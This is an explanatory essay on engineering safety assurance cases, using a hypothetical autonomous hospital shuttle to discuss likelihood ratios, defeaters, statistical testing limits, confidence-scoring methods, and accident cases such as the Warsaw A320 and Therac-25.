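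This has some merit. The company's evidence for "there is no other kind of injury collision" is a hazard analysis, and a careful hazard analysis can still miss the doors. The uncertainty has moved from the reasoning step to the side-claim, and from there to the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this when they describe their premises as "reasonable or plausible" rather than certain. Both camps have the same doubts about the shuttle, but the deductive form has a practical advantage, because a reviewer can find the doubt written out as a sentence and challenge it. Its drawback is that a fully deductive case looks like a mathematical proof, and a hurried reader may treat it as one.

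### How much one piece of evidence counts

Logic can't tell the council how strongly the trials support a claim. For that, Bloomfield and Rushby borrow a method that I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking. The reviewer asks how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how probable it would be if the claim were false. The first figure divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*:

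P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

A ratio above one supports the claim, a ratio below one counts against it, and a ratio of one means that the evidence is irrelevant. (Good used the logarithm of this ratio, which turns those three cases into positive, negative and zero.)

One claim lower down the shuttle's tree is that, at any time between sunrise and sunset, the shuttle detects cyclists early enough to stop. To test this, the company sends a dummy cyclist across a test track 200 times around noon, and the shuttle passes if it stops every time. Suppose the shuttle has a 95% chance of passing if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false, because some faults don't show at noon. If the shuttle passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3.2.

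The reviewer multiplies the ratio by the odds she gave the claim beforehand. If she thought the claim as likely true as false, her odds were 1 to 1 and are now 3.2 to 1, which is a probability of 3.2 / 4.2, or about 76%. If she began at 10%, the same result raises that only to about 26%. A failure would have shifted her odds more than a pass. Its ratio is 0.05 / 0.70, or about 0.07, which would take her from even odds down to a probability of about 7%.

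People often overlook the second figure in the ratio, the probability that a faulty shuttle would pass. A test that nearly every faulty shuttle passes provides almost no evidence that a shuttle works, even though a pass feels like strong support because a working shuttle will very probably pass. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 paper gives an example from software testing. Engineers rely on a program to judge whether each test result is correct, and their evidence that they can trust it is that it performed well on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, that evidence gives no support for trusting the program on the changed requirements, because the old results would look the same whether it judged those correctly or not.

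Evidence can also raise the probability of a compound claim without supporting all of it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example that learning a card is an ace makes it more likely to be the ace of hearts, but no more likely to be red. Similarly, trials with pedestrians raise the probability that the shuttle "stops for pedestrians and cyclists" even if they provide no information about cyclists. Splitting the claim and requiring evidence for each part solves this problem.

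The 0.30 in the shuttle example is invented, and in practice it would be somebody's judgement. In most cases Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend putting numbers on individual pieces of evidence at all, and think that "low", "medium" and "high" will do. The benefit comes from making someone consider how a faulty system could have produced the same result. (Whether anyone can combine such judgements into one figure for a whole case is a harder question.)

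### Why a second test may add little

Suppose the company repeats the noon trials and the shuttle passes again. The second ratio has to take the first result into account. Most faulty shuttles that pass at noon have a fault that noon doesn't reveal, such as a camera that can't see in low sun, so they will very likely pass again. If their chance of passing again is 90%, against 95% for a shuttle without the fault, the second ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and the reviewer moves from 76% to 77%. Multiplying by 3.2 a second time would wrongly bring the reviewer to 91%.

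A shuttle with the camera fault might well fail a different trial, held at the hospital crossing an hour before sunset. If the chances of passing that trial are again 95% and 30%, even after the pass at noon, the reviewer does reach 91%. Bloomfield and Rushby derive from the laws of probability that, in general, the best second piece of evidence is one that would be surprising given the first alone, but unsurprising if the claim is also true. After a successful round of tests, for example, they would rather see an analysis of the program's code than more of the same tests.

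Adding a second, quite different argument for a claim doesn't always increase confidence in it. Goodenough and colleagues report a result by Bev Littlewood and David Wright, who modelled a claim that rested on two separate arguments. Confidence in the claim might be no higher than with one argument alone, and in theory it could be lower, because the second argument may cast doubt on something the first one assumed. For example, if the sunset trial shows that the test crew has been recording distances wrongly, the noon results are in doubt too.

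### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an MIT aeronautics professor who studies accidents, thinks that safety cases start from the wrong goal. People tend to look for evidence that fits what they already believe or hope, which psychologists call *confirmation bias*. In her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* (2011), she argues that people who set out to prove a system safe will focus on the evidence that it is, and that there is "always a way to argue that something is safe". She adds that most of the safety cases she has seen in the literature are incorrect.

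A company can mislead a reviewer without lying if it reports only a successful trial. Suppose the company runs five different trials, a faulty shuttle has an independent 30% chance of passing each one, and the company puts one successful trial in its safety case. The chance that a faulty shuttle passes at least one of the five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, and a good shuttle is almost certain to pass at least one. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.2, so a reviewer who knows how the company chose the trial should raise their confidence that the shuttle is good from 50% to 55%. A reviewer who doesn't know will raise it to 76%.

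Reviewers may not correct for this. In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes* (2014), Leveson argues that they share the authors' bias, and that no regulator can be an expert in every kind of argument an applicant might invent. She prefers rules that prescribe a process, because an applicant who must follow fixed steps doesn't choose what information to give the regulator. She also objects to using hazard analysis as proof. *Safe by design?* (2020), a blog post about one of her talks, quotes her final slide, which says that such an analysis can find problems but can't prove there are none, and that the right goal is exploration.

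In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another contributor to the mailing list disagreed, replying that some companies submit the same case for the same equipment to aviation regulators, who don't require safety cases, and to regulators who do. He said he saw no systematic bias in how assessors approached the two. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that prescriptive regulation may protect against confirmation bias less than Leveson hopes. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the other criticisms of safety cases but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

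Leveson seems right about the mechanism. A fixed list of tests prevents the trick with the five trials, although someone still has to choose the list and interpret the results. A safety case can get the same protection if the company and the council agree on the trials beforehand and the company reports every result. This doesn't address the harder part of her objection, which concerns the trials nobody thought to run.

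### Looking for reasons to doubt

The usual answer is to make doubt part of the job. A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. Goodenough and colleagues distinguish three types, according to what each one attacks:

- A *rebutting* defeater contradicts the claim itself. A video shows the shuttle failing to stop for a cyclist.
- An *undermining* defeater attacks the evidence. The crew ran the trials with software version 4.1.
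- An *undercutting* defeater attacks the inference. The trials were accurate, but the test track is flat and the road outside the hospital slopes downhill.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby treat a claim as unsupported once someone raises a defeater against it, even if that person has given no reasons yet. Suppose a reviewer writes "low sun blinds the camera" next to the claim about detecting cyclists. That claim loses its support, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the main one. The company then investigates. If trials with the camera covered show that the radar alone stops the shuttle in time, the company has refuted the defeater, and it keeps the exchange on file for anyone who later raises the same concern. If the reviewer is right, the company must change the shuttle, narrow the claim to exclude the hour before sunset, or accept the problem as a *residual risk* and justify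 why the risk is small enough to tolerate.

Barrett and colleagues apply the same rule to safety cases for advanced AI and don't consider a case complete until its authors have dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Because new threats can appear after a system is in use, they also propose a way to decide which defeaters to tackle first.

*Eliminative argumentation* takes this further and builds the whole case from doubts. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that people could establish a theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. Engineers start from "the shuttle is unsafe", list everything that could make it so, and try to eliminate each item. BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for cars and other safety-critical products, adopted the method. Its paper *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* reports that asking an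 engineer to argue that the system is unsafe puts confirmation bias to good use, because the engineer then looks for faults. The company is describing its own practice, without a comparison group, but the reasoning is plausible.

Goodenough and colleagues measure confidence by how many of the identified defeaters the engineers have eliminated. The count is useful for tracking progress but poor for comparing systems, because a lazy team that thinks of three defeaters and eliminates all three gets a perfect score, while a diligent team that eliminates 58 out of 60 does not. The method also needs the same side-claim as an ordinary argument, because eliminating every defeater on the list shows that the shuttle is safe only if the list is complete. Goodenough and colleagues themselves say that nobody will ever identify all the defeaters.

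### When to stop looking

Since the list never ends, someone has to decide when it is long enough. Bloomfield and Rushby take their stopping rule from the philosophy of knowledge. A case is *indefeasible* when its authors have considered all credible doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. Some doubts may stay unresolved, provided that the authors have consciously accepted them. The shuttle company might accept that it can't predict what a drunk pedestrian will do, as long as it has estimated the risk and recorded its reasons.

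This answers Leveson much better than a promise to be objective does. Under the older practice, a company could finish its case without writing down any reason the shuttle might be dangerous. Assurance 2.0 lets a reviewer ask to see the defeaters, check how the company dealt with each one, and question whether the list is complete if it has only four.

But the same people who want the shuttle to run may also decide which doubts are "credible" and when they have looked hard enough. Confirmation bias can affect those decisions as easily as the choice of evidence. The software tool that supports Assurance 2.0 doesn't prevent this. It treats every reasoning step as sound unless somebody attaches a defeater, so a team that raises no doubts gets the same clean result as a team that has none left. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby also leave the systematic search for defeaters to a separate document,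 although Leveson's objection is mostly about that search.

A thorough search can fail too. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* as cases where costly assessments were badly wrong. They argue that engineers should include the chance of such an error when they state the risk. Experiments are needed to find out whether using defeaters makes errors less common. Andrew Rae, a safety researcher then at the University of York, suggested some in the 2014 discussion with Leveson, such as testing whether an explicit argument helps or hinders reviewers in finding weaknesses, and whether telling reviewers that a system is probably safe makes them miss more.

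Indefeasibility is hardest to reach for systems that learn from data. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that justified confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works. Engineers can explain why the shuttle's brakes stop it, so they know where to look for faults. They can't explain in the same way why its vision software takes one shape for a child and another for a litter bin. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be infeasible to find such explanations for AI components after the fact, and mention the alternative of designing the rest of the system to need little or no trust in those components. The company could fit a simple radar brake that stops the shuttle for anything in its path, whatever the vision software reports, and base its safety argument on the brake.

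## How certain can the evidence make us?

For some claims, engineers can calculate how much testing they need. Suppose the shuttle company claims that the emergency brake fails less than once in every 1,000 times the shuttle needs it. Engineers can stage emergencies repeatedly on a test track and count the failures.

### Counting trials without a failure

Let p be the probability that the brake fails in one trial. It then works with probability 1 − p, and if the trials are independent, it works n times in a row with probability

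(1 − p)ⁿ

A brake exactly at the limit has p = 0.001. It would get through 200 trials without a failure 82% of the time, so 200 successes give the council little reason to believe the claim. The company needs enough trials that a brake this bad would probably have failed by then. If it wants the chance of a clean run to be no more than 5%, it has to solve 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n = 2,995. For a chance of no more than 1%, it needs 4,603 trials. A brake worse than the limit is even less likely to get through. Engineers say that 2,995 trials without a failure show the claim "at 95% confidence", and that 4,603 show it at 99%. (For small p, the 95% figure is close to 3 divided by p.)

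At five minutes each, 2,995 trials take about 250 hours, so the company can run them. But the calculation assumes that the staged emergencies resemble real ones, that somebody notices every failure, and that nobody changes the brake during the trials.

Nobody can stage a year of traffic, so the company has to test its main claim by counting kilometres driven. A shuttle that averages one injury collision per million kilometres has a chance of e⁻ᵈ of driving d million kilometres without one, which falls to 5% at about 3.0 million km. One shuttle driving 40,000 km a year would need 75 years to cover that distance. Seventy-five shuttles could cover it in one year, but they would change the traffic on route R, and the claim is about the route with its present traffic. A single year of 40,000 km without an injury collision rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above 75 injury collisions per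 million kilometres.

A test that allows one collision needs more distance. For a shuttle at the limit, the chance of at most one collision is (1 + d)e⁻ᵈ, which falls to 5% at about 4.7 million km. The company has to choose between the two tests in advance. If it plans to drive 3.0 million km and extends the test to 4.7 million only after a collision, a shuttle at the limit has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

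### What 95% confidence leaves out

In a test with "95% confidence", a brake at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that a brake that passed is bad also depends on how common bad brakes were to begin with, so "95% confidence" does not mean a 95% probability that the claim is true.

Suppose manufacturers submit 100 brake designs, of which ten practically never fail and 90 fail once in 1,000 trials. All ten good designs pass a test of 2,995 trials without a failure, and so do about 4.5 of the bad ones. A design that passes therefore has a 69% chance of being good (10 / 14.5). If 90 of the designs had been good and ten bad, a design that passed the same test would have a chance above 99%.

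The two numbers can coincide, which may be why people confuse them. If a reviewer starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, 2,994 clean trials make her 95% sure that p is below 0.001. But this means that before any trials, she gives the claim a probability of only 0.1% and sees a 50% chance that the brake fails more than half the time. Hardly anyone believes that about a brake from a competent manufacturer.

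### Where testing runs out

Airliner software has much stricter limits. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall that requirements for a failure probability below one in a billion per hour prompted their work two decades earlier. Showing such a rate at 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one computer or 34 years for 10,000 computers. Their original paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), concluded that the requirements for critical software are often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art.

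In the same year, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, looked for ways around the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours before its first failure, so engineers testing 10,000 copies side by side would wait an average of 114 years to see one fail.

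One possible shortcut is to extrapolate. As programmers remove bugs one by one, the program fails less often, and a curve fitted to the failure rates predicts how reliable it will become. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. Even if the trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and they would have to run the program for about 340,000 years to find the last one.

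Faster testing helps only with systems that seldom receive inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing takes about 16 months for a system that receives one input a day, if engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it is no faster than flying it. The shuttle's emergency brake is much easier to test than its driving because the brake is seldom needed.

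Cars have a looser limit than aircraft, but it is still hard to test. *Driving to Safety* (Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about twelve and a half years.

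### Waymo's 270 million miles

By 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had nearly covered the distance that in 2016 had looked like a reason to give up on proving safety by driving. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as *Fortune* reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…* (2026).

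This is very strong evidence about injuries, which are far more common than deaths. The distance is about 145 times the 3.0 million km that the shuttle company needs. The analysis is Waymo's own and depends on which human drivers count as comparable, but an error in that choice would have to be enormous to explain a gap of 82%. The evidence about deaths is weaker. The requirement of 275 million miles applies only if there are no deaths, and one death would raise it to about 435 million. Waymo also changed its software over that distance, so the total describes a series of systems and not just the latest version.

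A good average safety record can also hide poor performance in particular conditions. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. After the ban, it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars kept running on city streets.

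The 82% is consistent with this, because the cars could have a superb crash record overall and still handle closed freeways badly when closures make up a tiny share of the miles. On route R, suppose 1% of the shuttle's kilometres pass roadworks, and it has 50 injury collisions per million kilometres there and 0.4 elsewhere. Its average would be about 0.9, so the main claim would be true, but the workers at the roadside would face 125 times the rate elsewhere. Crash statistics would also have missed the freeway problem, because it caused no crashes. To find such problems before they hurt anyone, a company has to examine each condition separately and record near misses as well as collisions.

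### Adding a belief to the record

Engineers usually know more about a system than testing alone can show, because they have read the code, analysed the design and perhaps proved parts of it correct. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, define confidence in a claim as a person's estimate of the probability that it is true. They note, citing 2013 work by Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo, that engineers can use *conservative Bayesian inference* to combine this estimate with a failure-free record and get a believable worst case for long-term reliability.

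An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a full prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate before the test, and hardly anyone can give one honestly. The simplest conservative version requires only the probability P that the system has no fault that could cause the failure in question. It assigns the remaining probability, 1 − P, to whichever failure rate gives the worst prediction.

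Take the interlock that stops the shuttle from moving with its doors open. Suppose that a reviewer has studied a mathematical proof of its software and is 90% sure that the software is free of faults, and that a test rig then runs the interlock n = 100,000 times without a failure. If there is a fault and it causes a failure with probability q each time, the chance of at least one failure in the next m uses is

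(1 − P) × [(1 − q)ⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The reviewer doesn't know q, so she picks the value that gives the highest chance of failure in the next 100,000 uses. A fault that causes frequent failures would almost certainly have shown up on the rig, while one that causes extremely rare failures will probably stay hidden during those uses too. The worst case is a fault between these two, with about an even chance of having shown up already. With P at 90%, the formula then gives a 2.6% chance of failure, and the true figure can't be higher if her 90% is right.

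| Belief beforehand that the interlock is free of faults | Worst-case chance of failure in the next 100,000 uses | In the next million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 17% | 40% |
| 90% | 2.6% | 7.3% |
| 99% | 0.25% | 0.72% |

Without a reason to think the software might be perfect, a rig test of 100,000 uses is weak evidence about the next million and sets no useful limit on the risk. The table also shows that raising a reviewer's confidence in perfection from 90% to 99% cuts the risk by a factor of ten, but no test result can show whether she is justified in choosing 99% or merely optimistic. She also can't use the rig test both to arrive at the 90% and to update it.

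Even perfect software wouldn't stop a van from running into the shuttle, so for the main collision claim the reviewer can replace "free of faults" with "has a collision rate below some very small figure". This gives a similar but weaker limit.

### Scores for whole arguments

The obvious source for the reviewer's 90% is the assurance case. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed ways to calculate such a figure. An analyst gives each piece of evidence a number, and a formula combines the numbers at each level of the tree, up to the main claim.

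Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such methods for NASA. They reproduced each inventor's example, then changed it slightly and checked whether the answer still made sense. They kept the original weights and formulas, which made it hard to argue that they had misused the method. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example that didn't suit this kind of test.

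One method for scoring safety claims let good evidence mask bad evidence. Graydon and Holloway extended an example to 21 hazards, all with decent evidence, and got a score of 0.801 for the main safety claim. When they supposed that the evidence for one hazard was terrible, the score fell only to 0.765, which is still acceptable under the method. When they then merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, the score dropped to 0.079. An engineer could therefore make the system look safe or unsafe by choosing how finely to divide the hazards.

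Another method's result barely changed when the hazard analysis was worthless. It gave 89% confidence that the system was safe when confidence that the list of hazards was complete was 85%, and still gave 86% when confidence in the list was 0.1%. A third method instead magnified small doubts. An assessor with high confidence or better in the handling of each of twenty hazards ended up with very low confidence overall.

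Graydon and Holloway say that nobody has shown these uses of probability theory to be trustworthy, and that without such evidence nobody should rely on them when deciding whether to put a critical system into service. They don't say that the theory itself is wrong. The inputs can also be too inconsistent for any formula to turn them into a precise answer. Graydon's earlier survey, *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, describes an exercise in which twelve experts estimated how often one system would fail. Three gave it a very high failure rate to express their doubts, and the average estimates of the other nine ranged over two or three orders of magnitude.

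### Logic first, numbers second

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these failures come from using one number for several purposes. In their method, reviewers first settle the defeaters and check that the argument is logically sound, and only then calculate confidence. They would not calculate it for the case with one terrible piece of evidence, because a reviewer would already have rejected the claim that rests on that evidence.

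They also drop the idea that one formula suits every argument. Their report works through a claim with three sub-claims, in which the assessor has confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. The answer depends heavily on how the sub-claims relate to one another:

| Relation between the sub-claims | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All must hold, and nobody knows how they are connected | Add the doubts and subtract from one | 0.55 |
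| All must hold, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.61 |
| Each covers a separate share of the risk (here 50%, 30% and 20%) | Take the weighted average | 0.87 |
| Each supports the whole claim, on independent grounds | Multiply the doubts and subtract from one | 0.997 |

The same three inputs produce 150 times as much doubt in the top row as in the bottom row, so a confidence score means very little unless the formula is named. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the first two calculations but now keep them for special cases, because both give very low confidence in any large argument.

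The method gives appropriately low confidence when the hazard analysis is worthless. It multiplies confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence in the side-claim that the list of hazards is complete, so 90% for the first and 0.1% for the second give 0.09% overall.

The weighted average is harder to defend. If the council is 99% sure of one sub-claim and 60% sure of another, and the main claim needs both, then the main claim can't be more than 60% likely. With equal weights, the average is 79.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence as the probability that the claim is true, and the average isn't that probability, though it may be a fair measure of how much of the risk the evidence covers. They would presumably answer that a sub-claim at 60% should fail the logical check. But they give no figure at which a claim stops counting as true, so much depends on the reviewer's judgement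 at that check.

One of their examples also gives an odd result. They are 95% confident from testing that a program has no unreachable code, and 90% confident from a separate analysis. Together these give 99.5%, which they multiply by their 90% confidence that the two methods are diverse and independent enough. The result is 89.5%, less than the 95% from testing alone. Learning that the second method might overlap with the first is a reason to ignore the second, and shouldn't lower confidence in the first.

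### Does the 2026 proposal fare better?

In May 2026 Herd and colleagues proposed a single set of rules, which they call a compositional semantics, for scoring a whole argument from its parts and the links between them. Each claim gets three numbers that add up to one, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The uncertainty number distinguishes a claim with mixed evidence from one that nobody has examined. If an engineer has r observations in favour of a claim and s against, belief is usually r / (r + s + 2), disbelief is s / (r + s + 2), and the rest is uncertainty. Ten observations in favour and none against therefore give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17.

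Each link in the tree also gets two judgements about the conclusion, one if the premise is true and one if the premise is false. In the worked example, complete belief in every piece of evidence gives a belief of only 0.86 in the main claim, because a little uncertainty enters at each link. Reviewers can see that loss and ask about the weakest link.

Herd and colleagues don't try their rules on Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, but the rules can be applied to them. They handle the worthless hazard analysis correctly as long as the analyst enters the completeness of the hazard list as an assumption and judges that the system can't be shown safe without it. They also prevent good evidence for 20 hazards from hiding terrible evidence for another, because they multiply the confidence in claims that must all hold, and one very low value makes the product low.

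But multiplying the beliefs again makes the total depend on how many hazards are listed. If each hazard has a belief of 0.95 and a disbelief of 0.05, the total belief is 0.95 for one hazard and 0.36 for twenty independent ones. If an engineer splits one hazard into twenty narrower ones, each would need a belief of about 0.997 to keep the total at 0.95, and the rules don't require anyone to make that adjustment.

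Conflicting evidence is the most serious case. Graydon and Holloway imagined a program with a strong mathematical proof in its favour and a failed test against it. An earlier method from the same family gave 49% belief and 49% disbelief in the software. Adding a weak code inspection that found no faults changed this to 51% belief and 47% disbelief. Herd and colleagues combine independent sources with the same formula, so they get the same result at that step. In practice, a failed test needs an explanation. It may reveal a wrong compiler setting that neither the proof nor the inspection could have caught, and that fault would remain however strongly the two agreed.

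The proposal therefore resolves two of the four counterexamples but not the other two. Bloomfield and Rushby's order of work would fix the last one, since a failed test is a defeater that somebody has to resolve before any scoring starts. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas assume independent evidence, which engineers often lack when several measurements use the same dataset or AI model, and that larger arguments require more judgements.

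Some researchers prefer words to numbers. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) proposes a language in which an assessor records, for example, "very high belief" in a claim, and defined rules carry such phrases up the tree. This avoids false precision, but people have been misled by words as well as numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" in different ways, and that managers of the space shuttle Challenger relied on risk figures while engineers worried about the seals in the cold. Numbers seem most useful for comparing two versions of the same argument, or for finding the step where a little more evidence would help most. They have not yet been shown to work as a pass mark for a whole safety case.

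### How sure is sure enough?

Even a rough confidence figure shows why the last bit of doubt matters. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the overall risk R when the argument itself might be wrong:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

P is the probability that the argument is right, R₁ is the risk if it is, and R₂ is the risk if it isn't. The shuttle's original argument gives a rate of 0.8 injury collisions per million kilometres. Suppose the council is 95% confident in that argument and thinks the rate could be ten if it is wrong. The overall rate is then 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.26, which is above the limit of one. The council would have to be about 98% confident to get below the limit.

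For stricter limits, the overall failure rate depends mostly on the chance that the argument is wrong. Suppose an argument supports a rate of one failure in a billion hours, reviewers are 99.9% confident in it, and the rate would be one failure in 100,000 hours if it were wrong. The overall rate is then about 11 failures in a billion hours. More testing of the kind already in the argument would hardly change that. To lower the rate, the reviewers would have to find out how the argument could be wrong, or the designers would have to add a backup that limits the harm if it is.

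In practice, then, the council can be certain only in the sense that no remaining doubt would change its decision, which is the stopping rule for defeaters. It can reach that point by reducing the doubt or by limiting the harm if the doubt proves justified. If the true rate is ten injury collisions per million kilometres, a fleet of 75 shuttles would cause about 30 in its first year, while a single shuttle would cause 0.4 on average. The council might reasonably accept an argument for one shuttle that it would reject for 75, and ask to see the first year's near misses before allowing a second.

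## How does safety assurance differ from software assurance?

Suppose the shuttle company sends the council a file showing that its software passed every test and meets every written requirement. The file is good evidence about the software, but the council asked about injury collisions, and a vehicle can hit someone even when its software does everything the requirements specify.

The US government's Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets security policy for systems such as those of the military and intelligence agencies, defines software assurance as the level of confidence that software functions as intended and is free from vulnerabilities, whether planted or accidental. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (8739.8B, 2022) has nearly the same wording, and its fuller description of the field adds that the software "does not function in an unintended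 manner". The addition is useful because a door controller that opens the shuttle's doors whenever a passenger presses the button functions as intended, but it might also open them at 30 km/h when the battery runs low.

Both definitions are about the software. An engineer can check most of what they cover at a desk, by running the code on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the requirements. Safety assurance is about harm from a whole system in its surroundings, so it also covers the brake pads, the rain, the attendant and the cyclist.

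NASA covers the two fields in one standard, together with independent verification and validation (checks by an organisation that is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer). *SWE-022*, a page of NASA's software handbook, lists "software assurance" as one of the disciplines within software assurance, alongside software quality and software safety. This grouping blurs a real difference, though it may suit an agency that wants one office to do all the work. *Software safety*, as NASA defines it, starts from hazards and looks for ways software could contribute to them or help control them, whereas an engineer can compare code with its requirements without considering hazards at all.

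### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. The crew expected a crosswind, so they came in fast and slightly banked, but the wind had shifted behind them. The right main wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left ones nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

During those nine seconds the aircraft hardly slowed. The *ground spoilers*, wing panels that destroy lift and press the aircraft onto its wheels, would deploy only if each main landing gear leg carried at least 6.3 tonnes or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The left leg carried no weight, and the right wheels were skimming over water and turning too slowly. The thrust reversers also required that load on both legs, and the pilots couldn't override the logic. The wheel brakes took about another four seconds to work. The aircraft ran off the end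 of the runway and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

The software had met its requirements, which existed for a good reason. A thrust reverser that deploys in flight can destroy an aircraft, as happened to a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand in 1991, killing 223 people. To prevent this, the A320's designers made the aircraft establish that it was on the ground before its thrust reversers could deploy, but this made it harder to stop after an uneven landing on a wet runway. The Polish investigators put the crew's decisions first among the causes, but also listed the design features that limited the use of the brakes. More testing of the code against its requirements wouldn't have helped, because the code would have passed.

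### The same fault in two machines

Software can also have a fault without making the system unsafe. The Therac-20, a radiation therapy machine of the early 1980s, could set up the beam wrongly if an operator corrected an entry quickly. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the machine's successor, report that this software fault led to blown fuses at a teaching centre in Chicago whenever a new class of students started using the machine. Protective circuits that didn't depend on the computer were shutting the beam off, so the fault was a nuisance and nobody got hurt.

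The manufacturer left those circuits out of the next model, the Therac-25, and relied on software instead. In 1986 the same fault caused massive overdoses in two patients at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, and both died.

For this fault, a software review should have failed both machines, but a safety review could reasonably have passed the Therac-20, because its protective circuits contained the fault. The Therac-20's years without harm showed that those circuits worked but gave almost no evidence that the software was sound, so they couldn't justify using the software in a machine without the circuits. NASA's standard now addresses this mistake by requiring projects to verify and validate a reused component for its intended use, to the same level as a similar new one.

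The two cases also cast doubt on the NASA handbook's claim that "a system cannot be deemed safe if it is not reliable". The claim is right for an airliner, which can't stop in flight. The shuttle can stop whenever a sensor fails, so it may be late every day and still be safe, as long as it doesn't stop somewhere dangerous, such as a level crossing.

### From a hazard to a line of code

Engineers join the two kinds of assurance with a chain that starts at a hazard and ends at evidence about the code. The hospital porter's discovery that the shuttle's doors open across a cycle lane could lead to this one:

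| Link | On the shuttle | How it could be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard | The doors open as a cyclist is about to pass | Nobody lists it |
| Safety requirement | The doors stay shut if a cyclist would reach them within three seconds | She needs longer than that to stop |
| Software requirement | The controller keeps the doors locked while the side sensor detects anything approaching within 15 metres | 15 metres isn't always three seconds |
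| Evidence of conformity | Tests or a proof that the controller does this | The tests miss a case |

At 18 km/h, a cyclist covers 15 metres in three seconds. On an electric bicycle at 25 km/h, she covers the same distance in about 2.2 seconds, so the doors may open in front of her even though the software meets its requirement.

The software engineers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave gave this link a compact form in the 1990s. Let S be the specification of the software, D the facts about the world that the designers rely on, and R the requirement that people care about. The designers need

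S and D together imply R

Evidence of conformity shows that the code satisfies the specification, S, but it can't show that the assumptions about the environment, D, are true. On the shuttle, D includes the assumption that no cyclist rides faster than 18 km/h, which nobody wrote down. At Warsaw, D included the assumption that an aircraft on the runway has either loaded both landing gear legs or spun up its wheels.

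NASA tries to keep software requirements connected to hazards by requiring projects to use the hazard analysis to decide which software is safety-critical. Software qualifies if, for example, it contributes to a hazard, controls one or limits the damage afterwards. Under the handbook, a statement that a given percentage of the hazards involving software trace to software requirements counts as objective evidence. The percentage is useful because programmers haven't been told about the untraced hazards. But the shuttle's door hazard would count as fully traced, and so would a requirement with one metre instead of 15. The handbook also estimates that a problem found in testing costs about 14 times as much to fix as one found while writing requirements, so questioning the 15 metres early can also save money.

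### The argument DO-178C leaves unstated

Rushby reconstructs the argument missing from the part of DO-178C, the airliner software guidelines, on reviewing *high-level requirements*. These describe what the software must do to meet the requirements for the system it belongs to.

On Rushby's reading, the claim is that the high-level software requirements correctly represent the system requirements. This is supported by two sub-claims, that everything in the system requirements appears correctly in the software requirements, and that everything in the software requirements is there because the system requires it. If the shuttle's system requirements call for a door lock, the software requirements must include it. They also mustn't include a maintenance command that opens the doors while the shuttle is moving if the system requirements don't call for one.

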